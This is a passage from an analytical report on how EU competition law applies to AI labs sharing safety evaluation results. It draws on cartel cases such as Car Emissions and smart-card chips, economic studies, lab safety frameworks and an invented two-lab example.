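For an exchange of AI safety results, the authority would compare when a lab released a model with when it would have done so if it had not heard about a rival's test. The lab's internal records might include evidence of this, such as a launch plan that someone rewrote the day after a call. Without such a document, the authority would have to separate the effect of the call from that of chip shortages, failed training runs and the lab's own safety concerns, any of which can move a launch by months.

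## Cases and market studies from other industries

The case closest to AI safety information is the Commission's 2021 *Car Emissions* decision. The Commission had to decide when joint work on cleaner cars by engineers from rival carmakers had become an agreement on how clean the cars would be. Other cases concern capacity, forecasts and advertising claims, and economists have measured what happened in two markets where sellers learned more about each other.

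### The size of a diesel car's tank

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which are poisonous gases. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) neutralises them by spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but empties the tank sooner, and a bigger tank costs more and takes up boot space. If drivers are to refill only once a year, the size of the tank limits how clean the exhaust can be.

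BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) discussed SCR at regular technical meetings called the "circles of five". Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that the meetings had a legitimate purpose, since the companies wanted to use SCR to meet nitrogen oxide limits the EU had introduced in 2007. But the Commission found that from June 2009 to October 2014 they also agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use on average. Each company then had little reason to fear that the others would sell cars that cleaned their exhaust much better than the law required.

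The Commission classified the conduct as a restriction by object, so it did not have to show that any car polluted more as a result. This was the first cartel it had punished solely for restricting technical development, without alleging coordination on prices, output or dividing up customers. But Article 101 lists limiting technical development as an example of prohibited coordination, so the companies could hardly argue that the offence was unknown. The European Union note cites the decision as authority for treating exchanges about future product characteristics as restrictions by object.

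The fines came to €875,189,000, according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021). Volkswagen's share was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million, while Daimler, which had reported the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million. Wolters Kluwer reports that the Commission took 20% off because the type of case was new and another 10% because the companies settled. BMW complained that the discount for novelty was too small. AI labs might not get a novelty discount, because the Commission now has a precedent for coordination on technology.

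BMW also maintains that it didn't follow the agreement. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that the company designed its tanks to be much larger than the working groups had agreed, that it fitted two tanks in most vehicles, and that the Commission's decision recognised this. BMW still had to pay a fine, because a by-object restriction is unlawful even if nobody carries it out. An AI lab that agreed on safeguards with its rivals and then adopted stricter ones would be in a similar position.

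The original charges were closer to the question of release dates. *Commission sends Statement of Objections to BMW, Daimler and VW* (2019) set out the European Commission's preliminary view that the companies had also coordinated between 2009 and 2014 "to avoid, or at least to delay" the introduction of particle filters in new petrol cars. The Commission later dropped this charge for lack of evidence, without deciding that competitors may agree on when to introduce a protective technology. Labs that jointly postponed a new safeguard would therefore risk the same accusation. A joint delay of a dangerous model is harder to compare with the filters, because the delay itself would be the protective measure.

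Since all three groups settled, no court has tested the Commission's reasoning in this case, so the decision carries less weight than *Banco BPN*.

### What the engineers were free to discuss

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department, DG Competition, sent the companies a letter about the rest of their work on SCR. The letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) lists eight areas of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further, with its reasons for each.

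| What the carmakers worked on together | Why the department did not object |
|---|---|
| A software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each carmaker entered its own data for each model, and sharing the platform did not appear to make cleaning less effective |
| Concentrating joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other cleaning technologies |
| A standard filler neck for the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved money |
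| Joint specifications for SCR parts | These set minimum quality requirements, and each carmaker could ask for more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could offer one product that suited all the cars |
| Warnings that the tank needed refilling | Customers did not appear to choose a car on this basis, and a uniform warning could help people who changed cars |
| A network of places to refill | The cars could not be sold without one, though any data on expected demand had to be anonymous and aggregated |
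| A common position on future emissions laws | The discussion was limited to influencing legislation, and the companies could not use it to coordinate their conduct |

The letter gives only the department's views and is not a Commission decision, but it is more practically useful to AI labs than the decision. A shared program for running dangerous-capability evaluations would resemble the dosing platform, as long as each lab tested its own models and kept the results to itself. A common list of minimum safeguards would resemble the joint specifications if every lab remained free to do more. The labs could also build a common channel for reporting incidents, similar to the refill network the carmakers discussed, and keep individual figures out of it.

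DG Competition accepted a joint approach to warnings because it saw no sign that drivers considered them when choosing a car. Tank size was different because it affected boot space, refilling and how clean the car was. If business customers ignore how well a model resists misuse, a joint approach to misuse resistance looks more like the one on warnings. But some labs advertise safety as a reason to buy their models, and the more this persuades customers, the more a joint approach to safeguards resembles an agreement on tank size.

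Lawyers disagree about how easy it is to draw the line between lawful and unlawful technical cooperation. In Herbert Smith Freehills' *Cartel Intel interview with Bo Vesterdorf* (2021), Vesterdorf, a former president of the EU's General Court, says that it may often be quite difficult to tell valuable cooperation from cooperation driven by a wish to avoid competing. Wolters Kluwer calls the line clear, since companies may cooperate as long as they don't limit a technology's full potential. That test works reasonably well for an exhaust system, but many AI safeguards deliberately limit what a model will do. Taken literally, the test would prohibit two labs from agreeing that their models should refuse to help design a virus.

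### Smaller tanks and dirtier air

*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to measure the effects of the agreement, which the Commission did not need to do. It combines data on new cars in seven European countries from 2007 to 2018 with on-road emissions tests. The diesel cars with SCR in those tests emitted on average three times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and almost three-quarters exceeded it. Their AdBlue tanks held about 16 litres, which by the paper's estimate was roughly 13 litres less than they needed to comply. Relative to the fuel they used, the three German groups' cars carried about 8% less AdBlue than other manufacturers' cars.

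The study first explains why the carmakers would want such an agreement. A small tank saves a carmaker money and boot space, but the carmaker also gains when its rivals fit large tanks, because their cars become more expensive and less roomy. If only sales mattered, each company would have wanted the others to clean their emissions more. The study therefore adds the penalty each company expected for breaking the emissions rules, including damage to its reputation. A joint reduction is worthwhile only if this expected penalty falls when rivals break the rules too, by at least as much as the profit a company loses because its rivals' tanks are also small. For the three groups together, the study estimates this minimum fall at between €69 million and €345 million, depending on the assumptions used.

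Carmakers had several reasons to expect lighter penalties if they broke the rules together. A government may hesitate to punish a large part of its national industry, and the blame is spread across several brands. A competitor that is also breaking the rules has less reason to report the others, and a small tank looks less suspicious if other cars have small tanks too.

By the study's estimate, car buyers and manufacturers both gained from the agreement, but the harm from extra pollution exceeded their gains, leaving society with a net loss of between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. The economists compare this loss with a fine of €2.7 billion, the figure before discounts. The fines BMW and Volkswagen had to pay came to less than the lowest estimate of the loss.

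The range is wide because nobody knows what the carmakers would have done separately. In one scenario, the whole industry would have obeyed the limits, while in another it would have broken them anyway and the agreement only made the tanks even smaller. The economists also could not observe the penalties the companies expected, so they inferred them from the companies' choices. The analysis is also in some tension with the Commission's case, which concerned cleaning beyond the legal minimum and left open whether the cars reached that minimum.

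Under the same model, AI labs could have a similar reason to weaken their safeguards together if they were subject to a safety rule that regulators found hard to check. Without such a rule, a lab would usually gain from its rivals being more careful, so an agreement between labs would more likely increase caution. That fits the safety researchers' argument that each lab would slow down if the others did. A joint slowdown might make customers wait for a better model in order to protect the public, whereas the diesel agreement gave buyers roomier cars at the public's expense.

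Alé-Chilet and colleagues note that the working group in *Car Emissions* consisted of engineers and operated separately from the companies' pricing departments. This separation did not protect the companies, because they were competing on the feature that the engineers were discussing. A clean team of safety researchers would have the same weakness if its members agreed on how strong their companies' safeguards would be. The engineers also kept notes of what they agreed, which Alé-Chilet and colleagues take as a sign that the group didn't expect an antitrust investigation.

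The comparison is weaker in other respects. The carmakers exchanged information as part of an agreement on what to build, so the case does not show that the exchange alone would have been unlawful. They also had years to prepare for a known change in the law, and one decision about tanks could affect the cars they sold for a long time. AI labs reconsider their safeguards with each new model, so an understanding between them would soon go out of date unless they renewed it. An authority would probably give this difference less weight if the labs had discussed the next model, because the understanding would only need to last until its launch.

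### Capacity in a market with falling prices

Smart-card chips go into SIM cards, bank cards and identity documents. Between September 2003 and September 2005, Infineon, Philips, Renesas and Samsung coordinated their pricing through a series of bilateral contacts. According to *Philips and Philips France v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2016), they exchanged information about prices in general and for particular customers, contract negotiations, production capacity and its use, and their future conduct. Other manufacturers, including Atmel and STMicroelectronics, sold these chips in Europe, but the Commission did not accuse them of taking part.

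The Commission imposed fines of about €138 million in 2014, according to *Koninklijke Philips NV and Philips France v Commission* (2018), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the appeals. The Commission fined Infineon €82.8 million, Samsung €35.1 million and Philips €20.1 million. Renesas, which had reported the cartel, paid nothing.

The contact most relevant to AI took place on 24 September 2003, when Infineon and Samsung told each other about their current and future capacities, their prices, and their strategies for developing the technology. Infineon later argued that occasional exchanges about prices and market trends could not do enough harm in such a competitive market. Infineon was right that the market was competitive, since technology was developing rapidly and prices were constantly falling, with large customers pushing them down further.

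In *Infineon Technologies AG v European Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It approved the reasoning that in a market where prices naturally fall, knowing a competitor's plans for prices, capacity and technology can help sellers slow the fall. It also held that whether exchanging such information is a restriction by object does not depend on how often the exchange takes place.

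This is the best answer in the case law to the claim that AI changes too quickly for coordination to work. Companies in a fast-moving market can't easily keep prices high for years, but they can still gain by slowing the fall in prices. A lab that knew its main competitor would be short of computing power until summer could delay a price cut it would otherwise have made in spring.

The case is less clear on whether information about capacity would be enough without prices. Infineon and Samsung discussed both on the same day, and the General Court held that the Commission did not have to show that each discussion was a restriction by object, as long as the practices taken together were a restriction by object. However, the Court also rejected Infineon's challenge to the Commission's treatment of the capacity discussions, finding that the Commission had explained why they could restrict competition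 and did not need to prove their effects. A lawyer can therefore cite the case to show that capacity plans are sensitive, but not as a ruling on two companies that exchanged only those plans.

Planned capacity is also easier to interpret for chip factories than for data centres. A manufacturer that plans more capacity will normally have more chips to sell. A lab can use the same computers to train a new model, run experiments or serve customers, so its total computing capacity is a weaker guide to its plans unless the lab also says how it will divide the computing time.

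Infineon continued to challenge its fine until 2020. The dispute had earlier included the authenticity of a November 2003 email that existed in several versions, but by then it was about individual contacts. In *Judgment in Case T-758/14 RENV Infineon Technologies AG v Commission* (2020), the General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had failed to prove one alleged contact with Renesas, and that Infineon had taken part in 10 of the cartel's 41 contacts. The court reduced the fine by almost €6 million, to €76,871,600. A lab that had only a few conversations with a competitor could therefore hope for a smaller fine, but it would still be liable. It would also benefit from keeping a reliable record of what its staff said, since it might have to prove this many years later.

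### Demand forecasts for an outdated technology

Cathode-ray tubes produced the picture in older televisions and computer monitors. In December 2012, the Commission fined their manufacturers a total of about €1.47 billion for two cartels, one for television tubes and one for monitor tubes, that had each lasted almost ten years. The companies had fixed prices, shared out markets and customers, and restricted output. Samsung SDI, which was fined about €151 million, challenged the decision before the General Court and lost.

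The European Union note cites the General Court's 2015 judgment in that challenge to show that exchanging demand forecasts can restrict competition by object. A company's forecast of customer demand also suggests how much it plans to produce. If manufacturers agree on what the market will need next year, they have a starting point for deciding how much each should make.

The case is a weak precedent for forecasts of AI capabilities. The forecasts served a cartel that also controlled prices and output, so nobody had to decide whether exchanging them would have been unlawful on its own. The technology was also in decline as buyers switched to flat screens, and the manufacturers had a common interest in managing their spare capacity. AI labs are instead building more capacity as fast as they can. Their forecasts may also have little to do with demand, such as an estimate of when a model will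 be able to design a pathogen. But the case shows that a prediction about the market as a whole can be sensitive when it comes from the companies that will shape that market.

### Agreeing not to advertise

In April 2025, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association, ACEA, about €458 million for colluding for 15 years over the recycling of old cars. The companies had agreed not to pay dismantling firms for taking old cars, and had shared sensitive information with each other about their individual contracts with those firms. They had also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled material a new car contained.

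The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the same industry under similar UK law. The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* records fines of £77,688,917, after a 20% discount for settling. The decision also covers two trade associations, ACEA and the British Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders. Mercedes-Benz had reported the conduct and paid no fine in either case.

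The advertising agreement matters for AI because it concerned a feature most people would regard as good for society. A carmaker whose cars were easier to recycle than the law required could have advertised this to attract customers, and competitors might then have tried to catch up. By agreeing not to advertise it, the companies avoided that pressure. AI labs could create the same problem if they agreed never to compare their safety results in advertising, or to publish only whether a model had passed. Customers would lose a way to choose the safer model, even if the labs said the agreement prevented misleading claims.

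This was an agreement to withhold information from customers, so it reveals little about when labs may share information with each other. Telling people how recyclable a car is also poses little danger, while a detailed report on an AI model's biological-weapons evaluation might help someone build such a weapon. A lab therefore has a good reason to withhold some details, but it can usually make that decision without its competitors. The recycling cases show why an authority might question their involvement.

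### Companies left out of the pool

*Insurance Ireland*, the case about the pool of car insurance claims, concerned the opposite problem, that some companies couldn't take part in information sharing that may have been useful. The Commission was concerned that Insurance Ireland, the association of insurers that ran the pool, had delayed or refused access to insurers with a legitimate interest in using it. An insurer that could not check a customer's previous claims would find it harder to detect fraud and set its prices, and might stay out of the Irish market.

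The association offered to change its rules and open the database to insurers that weren't members, using objective criteria and fair fees. The Commission made these commitments binding in June 2022. It imposed no fine, and a decision of this kind doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The case therefore shows what worries the Commission but has less weight than a finding of infringement.

If the leading AI labs pooled reports of attacks on their models, a smaller developer outside the group would have to discover the same attacks for itself, perhaps after criminals had used them against its customers. Large customers might also prefer a supplier with access to the pool. Because AI changes so quickly, delaying access could do almost as much damage as refusing it. A warning about a new attack may be of little use by the time a latecomer receives it, whereas an insurer can still use a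 claims record that is a few years old.

Admitting more companies is the obvious remedy, but it is harder for AI than for insurance. A full description of an attack can be dangerous in the wrong hands, and each new member could leak it. A larger group can also expose commercially sensitive information to more competitors. The labs could partly address these risks by telling everyone what a flaw is and how to fix it, while limiting the model names and detailed instructions for exploiting it to a few people. They would still need to explain why any developer that met reasonable security requirements could not have the same access as they did.

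### Concrete prices and airline seats

Competition cases often rest on the potential effects of an information exchange, but economists have also tried to measure the actual effects of greater transparency, for example in the Danish concrete market. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Customers had previously negotiated confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that publishing the real prices would help them bargain.

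Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*, found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year of the first publication of prices. They concluded that neither economic recovery nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. Their preferred explanation was that publication had helped sellers more than buyers, because each company could now see when a competitor offered a discount. The study follows prices over time only in the affected markets, so its evidence is weaker than a comparison with a similar market where nobody published prices, but an increase that large is hard to dismiss.

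Concrete is close to ideal for coordination between sellers because one company's mix is much the same as another's, it can't travel far before it sets, and only a few sellers serve each area. AI models, by contrast, differ from one another and change every few months. The authority published concrete prices, whereas AI labs would be sharing safety results and already publish many of their prices. For AI, the study is mainly useful as evidence that transparency can do harm even when everyone can see the information and the people who introduced it meant well.

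A study of American airlines is more relevant to compute plans. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022) investigated whether airlines used investor calls to coordinate cuts in the number of seats they offered. They analysed the text of the calls for discussion of "capacity discipline", the industry's term for not adding too many seats, and compared it with the number of seats on individual routes. When all the established airlines on a route had discussed the idea, they offered about 2% fewer seats there.

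The obvious alternative explanation is that each airline was simply telling investors about cuts it had already decided to make. The economists tested this and found that the reduction appeared only when the established airlines were all talking about capacity discipline at the same time. That makes coordination more plausible, but it does not prove that the airlines had an understanding, and a statistical result like this would not be enough to establish a concerted practice under Article 101. (The Commission has dealt with public announcements by competitors itself, in *Container Shipping*.)

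An effect of 2% would be very hard to detect in AI. Airlines fly the same routes every quarter, so economists could compare thousands of similar observations over more than a decade. The labs have released far fewer models, and no two launches happened under the same conditions. Airlines can also withdraw seats from a route within months, while a lab may have committed to a data centre years before it opens. To respond to a competitor's plans, a lab would find it easier to change how it uses its computers than how many it has, and outsiders seldom see how a lab decides to use them.

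## What evaluation results reveal about future products

Under *Banco BPN*, a fact about the past is strategic if a competitor can infer future conduct from it with sufficient precision. Test results on AI models can meet that condition more easily than most industrial data because several AI labs have announced what they will do if a model's abilities pass a certain level, which few manufacturers do for a fall in sales. A competitor that learns a lab's test results can therefore look up the likely response.

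### How a rival reads a test result

These rules are in each lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions under which they would hold back a model. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which calls for measurable levels of risk, known as systemic risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Californian law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and explain how they define and assess their thresholds.

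A lab that tells a competitor how an unreleased model did in a dangerous-capability evaluation also reveals that the model exists and is far enough along to be worth testing. The competitor may also learn what stage of training the model has reached, because labs run tests at set points. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, includes a round of lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency. If a real lab followed that schedule, mentioning a new round of tests would reveal that training had passed another doubling.

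Even a missing test can reveal an upcoming launch. METR's hypothetical developer repeats the full assessment of the best model it has on the market at least every six months, but can skip it if a more capable model will go on sale in less than a month. A competitor that could rule out the other exceptions would know that a launch was weeks away.

Evaluation scores show how much a model has improved, and at what. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A competitor that knew OpenAI was near this threshold would have a fair idea of how productive OpenAI's researchers had become.

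A result showing that a model had reached the next threshold, "Critical", would reveal even more. A model can reach it by producing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeping that up for several months. A competitor might then expect new models from OpenAI every few weeks. Alternatively, it might expect none for a while, because OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

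Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI is likely to have doubled the pace of progress. A private report that a model was close to meeting the first condition would be a safety warning, but competitors who saw it would also learn something about Anthropic's future research costs.

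A competitor that knows which threshold a model has crossed can work out what the lab still has to do before selling the model. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If the model reaches that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs strong security controls and protection against misuse by customers. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, it also needs protection against the model misbehaving. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic lists filters, access controls, rewards for people who find flaws, and security measures.

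Some safeguards also determine who can buy the model. OpenAI's possible safeguards include limiting access to people it trusts not to cause severe harm. In a hypothetical example from METR, a developer checks the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities. A competitor that heard a model had crossed a capability threshold requiring such safeguards could guess that ordinary customers would get a restricted version or have to wait, and could aim its own next product at those customers.

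Labs already publish enough for outsiders to make some of these inferences, including in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards and are usually published with the model. METR quotes OpenAI's finding from early 2025 that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Any reader could conclude that a later model would soon reach the High threshold, and in July OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached it. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Competitors could expect the next model to need a more elaborate safety case. They were free to draw these conclusions because the statements were public. A private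 score could have let one competitor draw them months earlier and with more confidence.

These inferences can also be wrong. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. A model treated as over a threshold therefore isn't always much better than the last one. Its launch may not be delayed either, because OpenAI expects to reuse existing safeguards for most deployments and starts work on new ones as soon as a model seems likely to need them. Anthropic's decisions have become harder to predict, since it now says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A competitor that had only the score would have to guess how Anthropic would judge it.

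### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some frameworks also make a competitor's test results relevant to a lab's own decisions. OpenAI's covers the case where another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", which in context means lowering them. OpenAI sets three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain "more protective than the other AI developer". It must also share information to support that last claim.

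Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out. In its announcement, OpenAI described the clause as a response to a competitor that releases a high-risk system, but the framework's wording also covers a competitor that has only developed one. The difference matters under Article 101 because anyone can see that a competitor has released a model, but OpenAI would usually need inside information to confirm that a competitor had a dangerous unreleased model and planned weak safeguards for it.

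The third condition prevents two labs from taking turns undercutting each other, because the more careful lab can relax its safeguards only while it stays more careful than the other. The condition gives less protection if a third developer is much less careful than both. Each lab could then compare itself with that developer and greatly lower its safeguards, unless the first condition stopped it.

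Anthropic has made several promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated research. The first also applies if Anthropic will soon have such a model.

| What Anthropic has to know about competitors | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| There is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
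| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It changed this because it thought the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful labs paused while others went ahead. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says earlier versions of the policy had already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

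These promises give a lab's safety team a reason to want information that Article 101 discourages it from getting. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about other developers to tell whether one of these promises applies, and its competitors have the missing information. For example, the first promise would not apply if Anthropic had a highly capable model and one competitor was close behind. If that competitor privately revealed that its project had failed and it was now a year behind, the promise might apply, and Anthropic might have to delay its launch.

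The competitor could also predict this, because Anthropic has published the promise. The Court in *Banco BPN* was concerned about information that shows how rivals would react to a firm's own move, and a published promise combined with a private test result could show that. A competitor might even understate its progress to keep Anthropic waiting, although Anthropic should be wary of an unsupported claim because it demands clear evidence.

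None of this makes the clauses unlawful, because each lab adopted its policy on its own and EU law allows a firm to adapt to what it independently learns about its competitors. OpenAI says it will review other companies' deployments and "any public evidence" of their safeguards when it assesses the existing level of risk. Anthropic hopes that other developers will invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can follow. Both policies could therefore work with public information. That information might sometimes leave a lab unsure whether a clause applied, and a competition problem would arise if the lab asked a rival for what was missing.

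Anthropic has to publish what it knows about how its "current and future model capabilities" and safeguards compare with competitors' if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models are also dangerous. If that argument plays a major role, it also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. An authority investigating an information exchange would probably ask for the comparison early, since it could show where Anthropic's information about its competitors came from.

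On 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, discussed such "marginal-risk clauses" with companies that have signed the Code of Practice. According to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, the AI Office stressed that developers should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The summary describes them as changing a developer's approach to safety when competitors deploy potentially unsafe models. A second CADE summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), describes them as advancing a model's capabilities in response to such deployments. OpenAI's clause is closer to the first description, and Anthropic's worry about pausing while others go ahead is closer to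 the second.

The AI Office was interpreting the Code, not competition law, and neither summary explains how a developer should find out what its competitors are doing. Labs that follow the Office's advice should rarely need to use a clause. But an exceptional case would probably be urgent, and a lab would then be most tempted to call a competitor and ask.

### A worked example with invented numbers

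Labs A and B and the figures that follow are invented. Each lab uses a test of 200 hacking challenges that would each take a human expert about eight hours. Lab A's framework sets a threshold at 50%, like the example threshold that METR suggests for cyberattacks. Lab A's current model, on sale since January, solves 36 of the challenges, or 18%. On 1 June, a new model solves 116, or 58%.

Lab A's framework now requires better filters against misuse and identity checks for some customers. Lab B, which has done similar work, estimates that the filters will take four weeks and the identity checks three. Lab A can do both at the same time and then needs two weeks for a final review, so the earliest launch is six weeks away, on 13 July. If the filters fail their first tests, they will need another four weeks, which would move the launch to 10 August.

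Before it heard the score, Lab B thought a launch was equally likely in any of the next 26 weeks, or about 4% for each week. It now expects the launch within a four-week window, so each of those weeks has a 25% chance if Lab B has no reason to favour any of them. More importantly, it expects no launch before 13 July.

Lab B had planned to cut its prices by 20% on 15 June, so that customers would sign up before Lab A's next model arrived. It now postpones the cut until 13 July. If it sells $100 million of the affected services in those four weeks, and would have sold the same quantity at the lower price, the postponement costs its customers $20 million. Nobody discussed prices, and Lab A may have shared the result only because it was worried about cyberattacks.

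Lab B's inference could be wrong if Lab A already had suitable filters and identity checks from an earlier model. Only the two-week review would then remain, and Lab A could launch on 15 June. A worse result can also point to an earlier launch, because a model that scored 40% would not need new safeguards.

Lab A could have told Lab B more or less than this, and the legal risk would change accordingly.

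| What Lab A shares | What Lab B can infer | Likely assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The test method, without scores | Lab A is worried about long hacking tasks | Usually an acceptable technical discussion |
| The released model's 18% | Little that it could not find out by testing the model itself | Low risk if Lab A adds nothing about its plans |
| The unreleased model's 58% | A much stronger model exists and will probably launch between 13 July and 10 August | Confidential and probably strategic, with a real risk of a restriction by object |
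| The 58% and a launch date of 27 July | How strong the next model is and when it will arrive | Clearly sensitive, and likely to be a restriction by object |

Sharing only the test method can still reveal information about unannounced models. If Lab A suddenly proposed a test with tasks that take experts forty hours, Lab B might suspect that the eight-hour tasks had become too easy for an unannounced Lab A model. The labs could reduce this risk by designing harder tests on a regular schedule, before anyone needs them, or by asking outside researchers to propose them.

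The score for the unreleased model is the hardest of the four to assess. An authority would have to prove that Lab B could use it to predict Lab A's conduct with sufficient precision, and Lab A could answer that the launch might have come any time between 15 June and 10 August. That argument would be good if Lab A often reused its safeguards. It would be weak if Lab A's last three models had each gone on sale six to ten weeks after crossing a threshold, since Lab B would know this from published documents. It would be weaker still if someone at Lab B had written in an internal message that the price cut could now wait.

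Once Lab A adds the date, it can no longer rely on that uncertainty. The date also does little for safety. Lab B might want to know about the result so that it could look for the same ability in its own models, but it could do that without knowing when Lab A's model will go on sale, and probably without knowing the exact score. A warning that models had recently become much better at long hacking tasks, with a description of the kind of task, would give it most of what it needed to start testing.

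### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The joint exercise of 2025 comes closest to the second version of the example. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites it as a case of joint safety testing. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings in August.

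The labs were testing alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives users or goes along with harmful requests. Alignment tests reveal less about a future product than dangerous-capability evaluations do, because they don't mainly measure how powerful the model is. The models were also already on sale, so OpenAI could have run many of the same tests on Claude by paying for access.

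When the two labs tested each other's models, they relaxed some of the safeguards, so each saw results that an ordinary customer could not have obtained in the same way. Each also had findings about the other for several weeks before publication that no third lab had. These facts would matter if the findings had revealed anything about a future launch, but weaknesses in a model already on sale usually don't reveal what a lab will launch next.

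The main risk in such an exercise comes from discussing the results. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after most of the testing and before the reports came out. If an OpenAI researcher had responded to a finding in July by saying a new model would fix the problem in two weeks, a low-risk exchange about old models would have become advance notice of a launch. The labs could avoid this by limiting replies to factual errors about the model tested, or by sending comments in writing so a lawyer could check them.

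When labs test only each other's released models, they may also find dangerous flaws late. If Anthropic finds such a flaw in a model that OpenAI is already selling, OpenAI can repair it, but people may have been exploiting it for months. The exercise therefore shows that labs can learn from each other's tests at little legal risk, but it does not show that they can do so early enough to prevent harm.

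### How quickly results go out of date

Labs could wait to share results until they become historical, which by the Commission's rule of thumb takes several times the length of a pricing cycle or contract. In AI, the cycle is short. OpenAI noted when it updated its framework that advances in reasoning have allowed it to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after less than three months.

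A result may not yet be historical when the lab replaces the model. If a new model arrives every two and a half months and "several times" means three or four, the rule of thumb gives seven and a half to ten months, which isn't much less than the one year the Commission used for tractors. The Commission also had prices and contracts in mind, and a business customer may sign an AI contract for a year or more even if the model changes every few months. A lab relying on the rule would be safer waiting about a year than waiting only until the next launch.

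A series of old scores stays useful for longer than a single one, because it shows how fast a lab's models improve. In the invented example, suppose that the model before the 18% one had solved 6% of the challenges. A competitor with both scores could see that the result had tripled and expect about 54% next time, close to the actual 58%. (It could not triple again, so this method would soon stop working.)

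The time between a test and a launch is probably the information that stays useful longest. If Lab A has taken six to ten weeks in the past, it may do so again as long as it uses the same review process and has to build new safeguards. Exchanging old test dates could therefore be more sensitive than exchanging old scores, even though dates look harmless. A lab that wanted to publish or share historical results could leave out the dates or give only the quarter.

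Old evaluation results are less useful to competitors, however, if the lab often changes its framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. If the threshold has changed since a test, a competitor can no longer be sure what the same result would require Anthropic to do.

The test date is a poor guide to how sensitive an unreleased model's result is. A score from January may still reveal the strength of a product that the lab is holding back until autumn, and could be more useful to a competitor in August than in January because the launch is closer. If the lab cancels the model, the result loses most of its value for predicting sales but still shows what the lab can build. If a lab decides not to sell a model but keeps using it internally to speed up research, an old result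 on self-improvement may still indicate how soon other products will arrive.

### Technical facts or product quality

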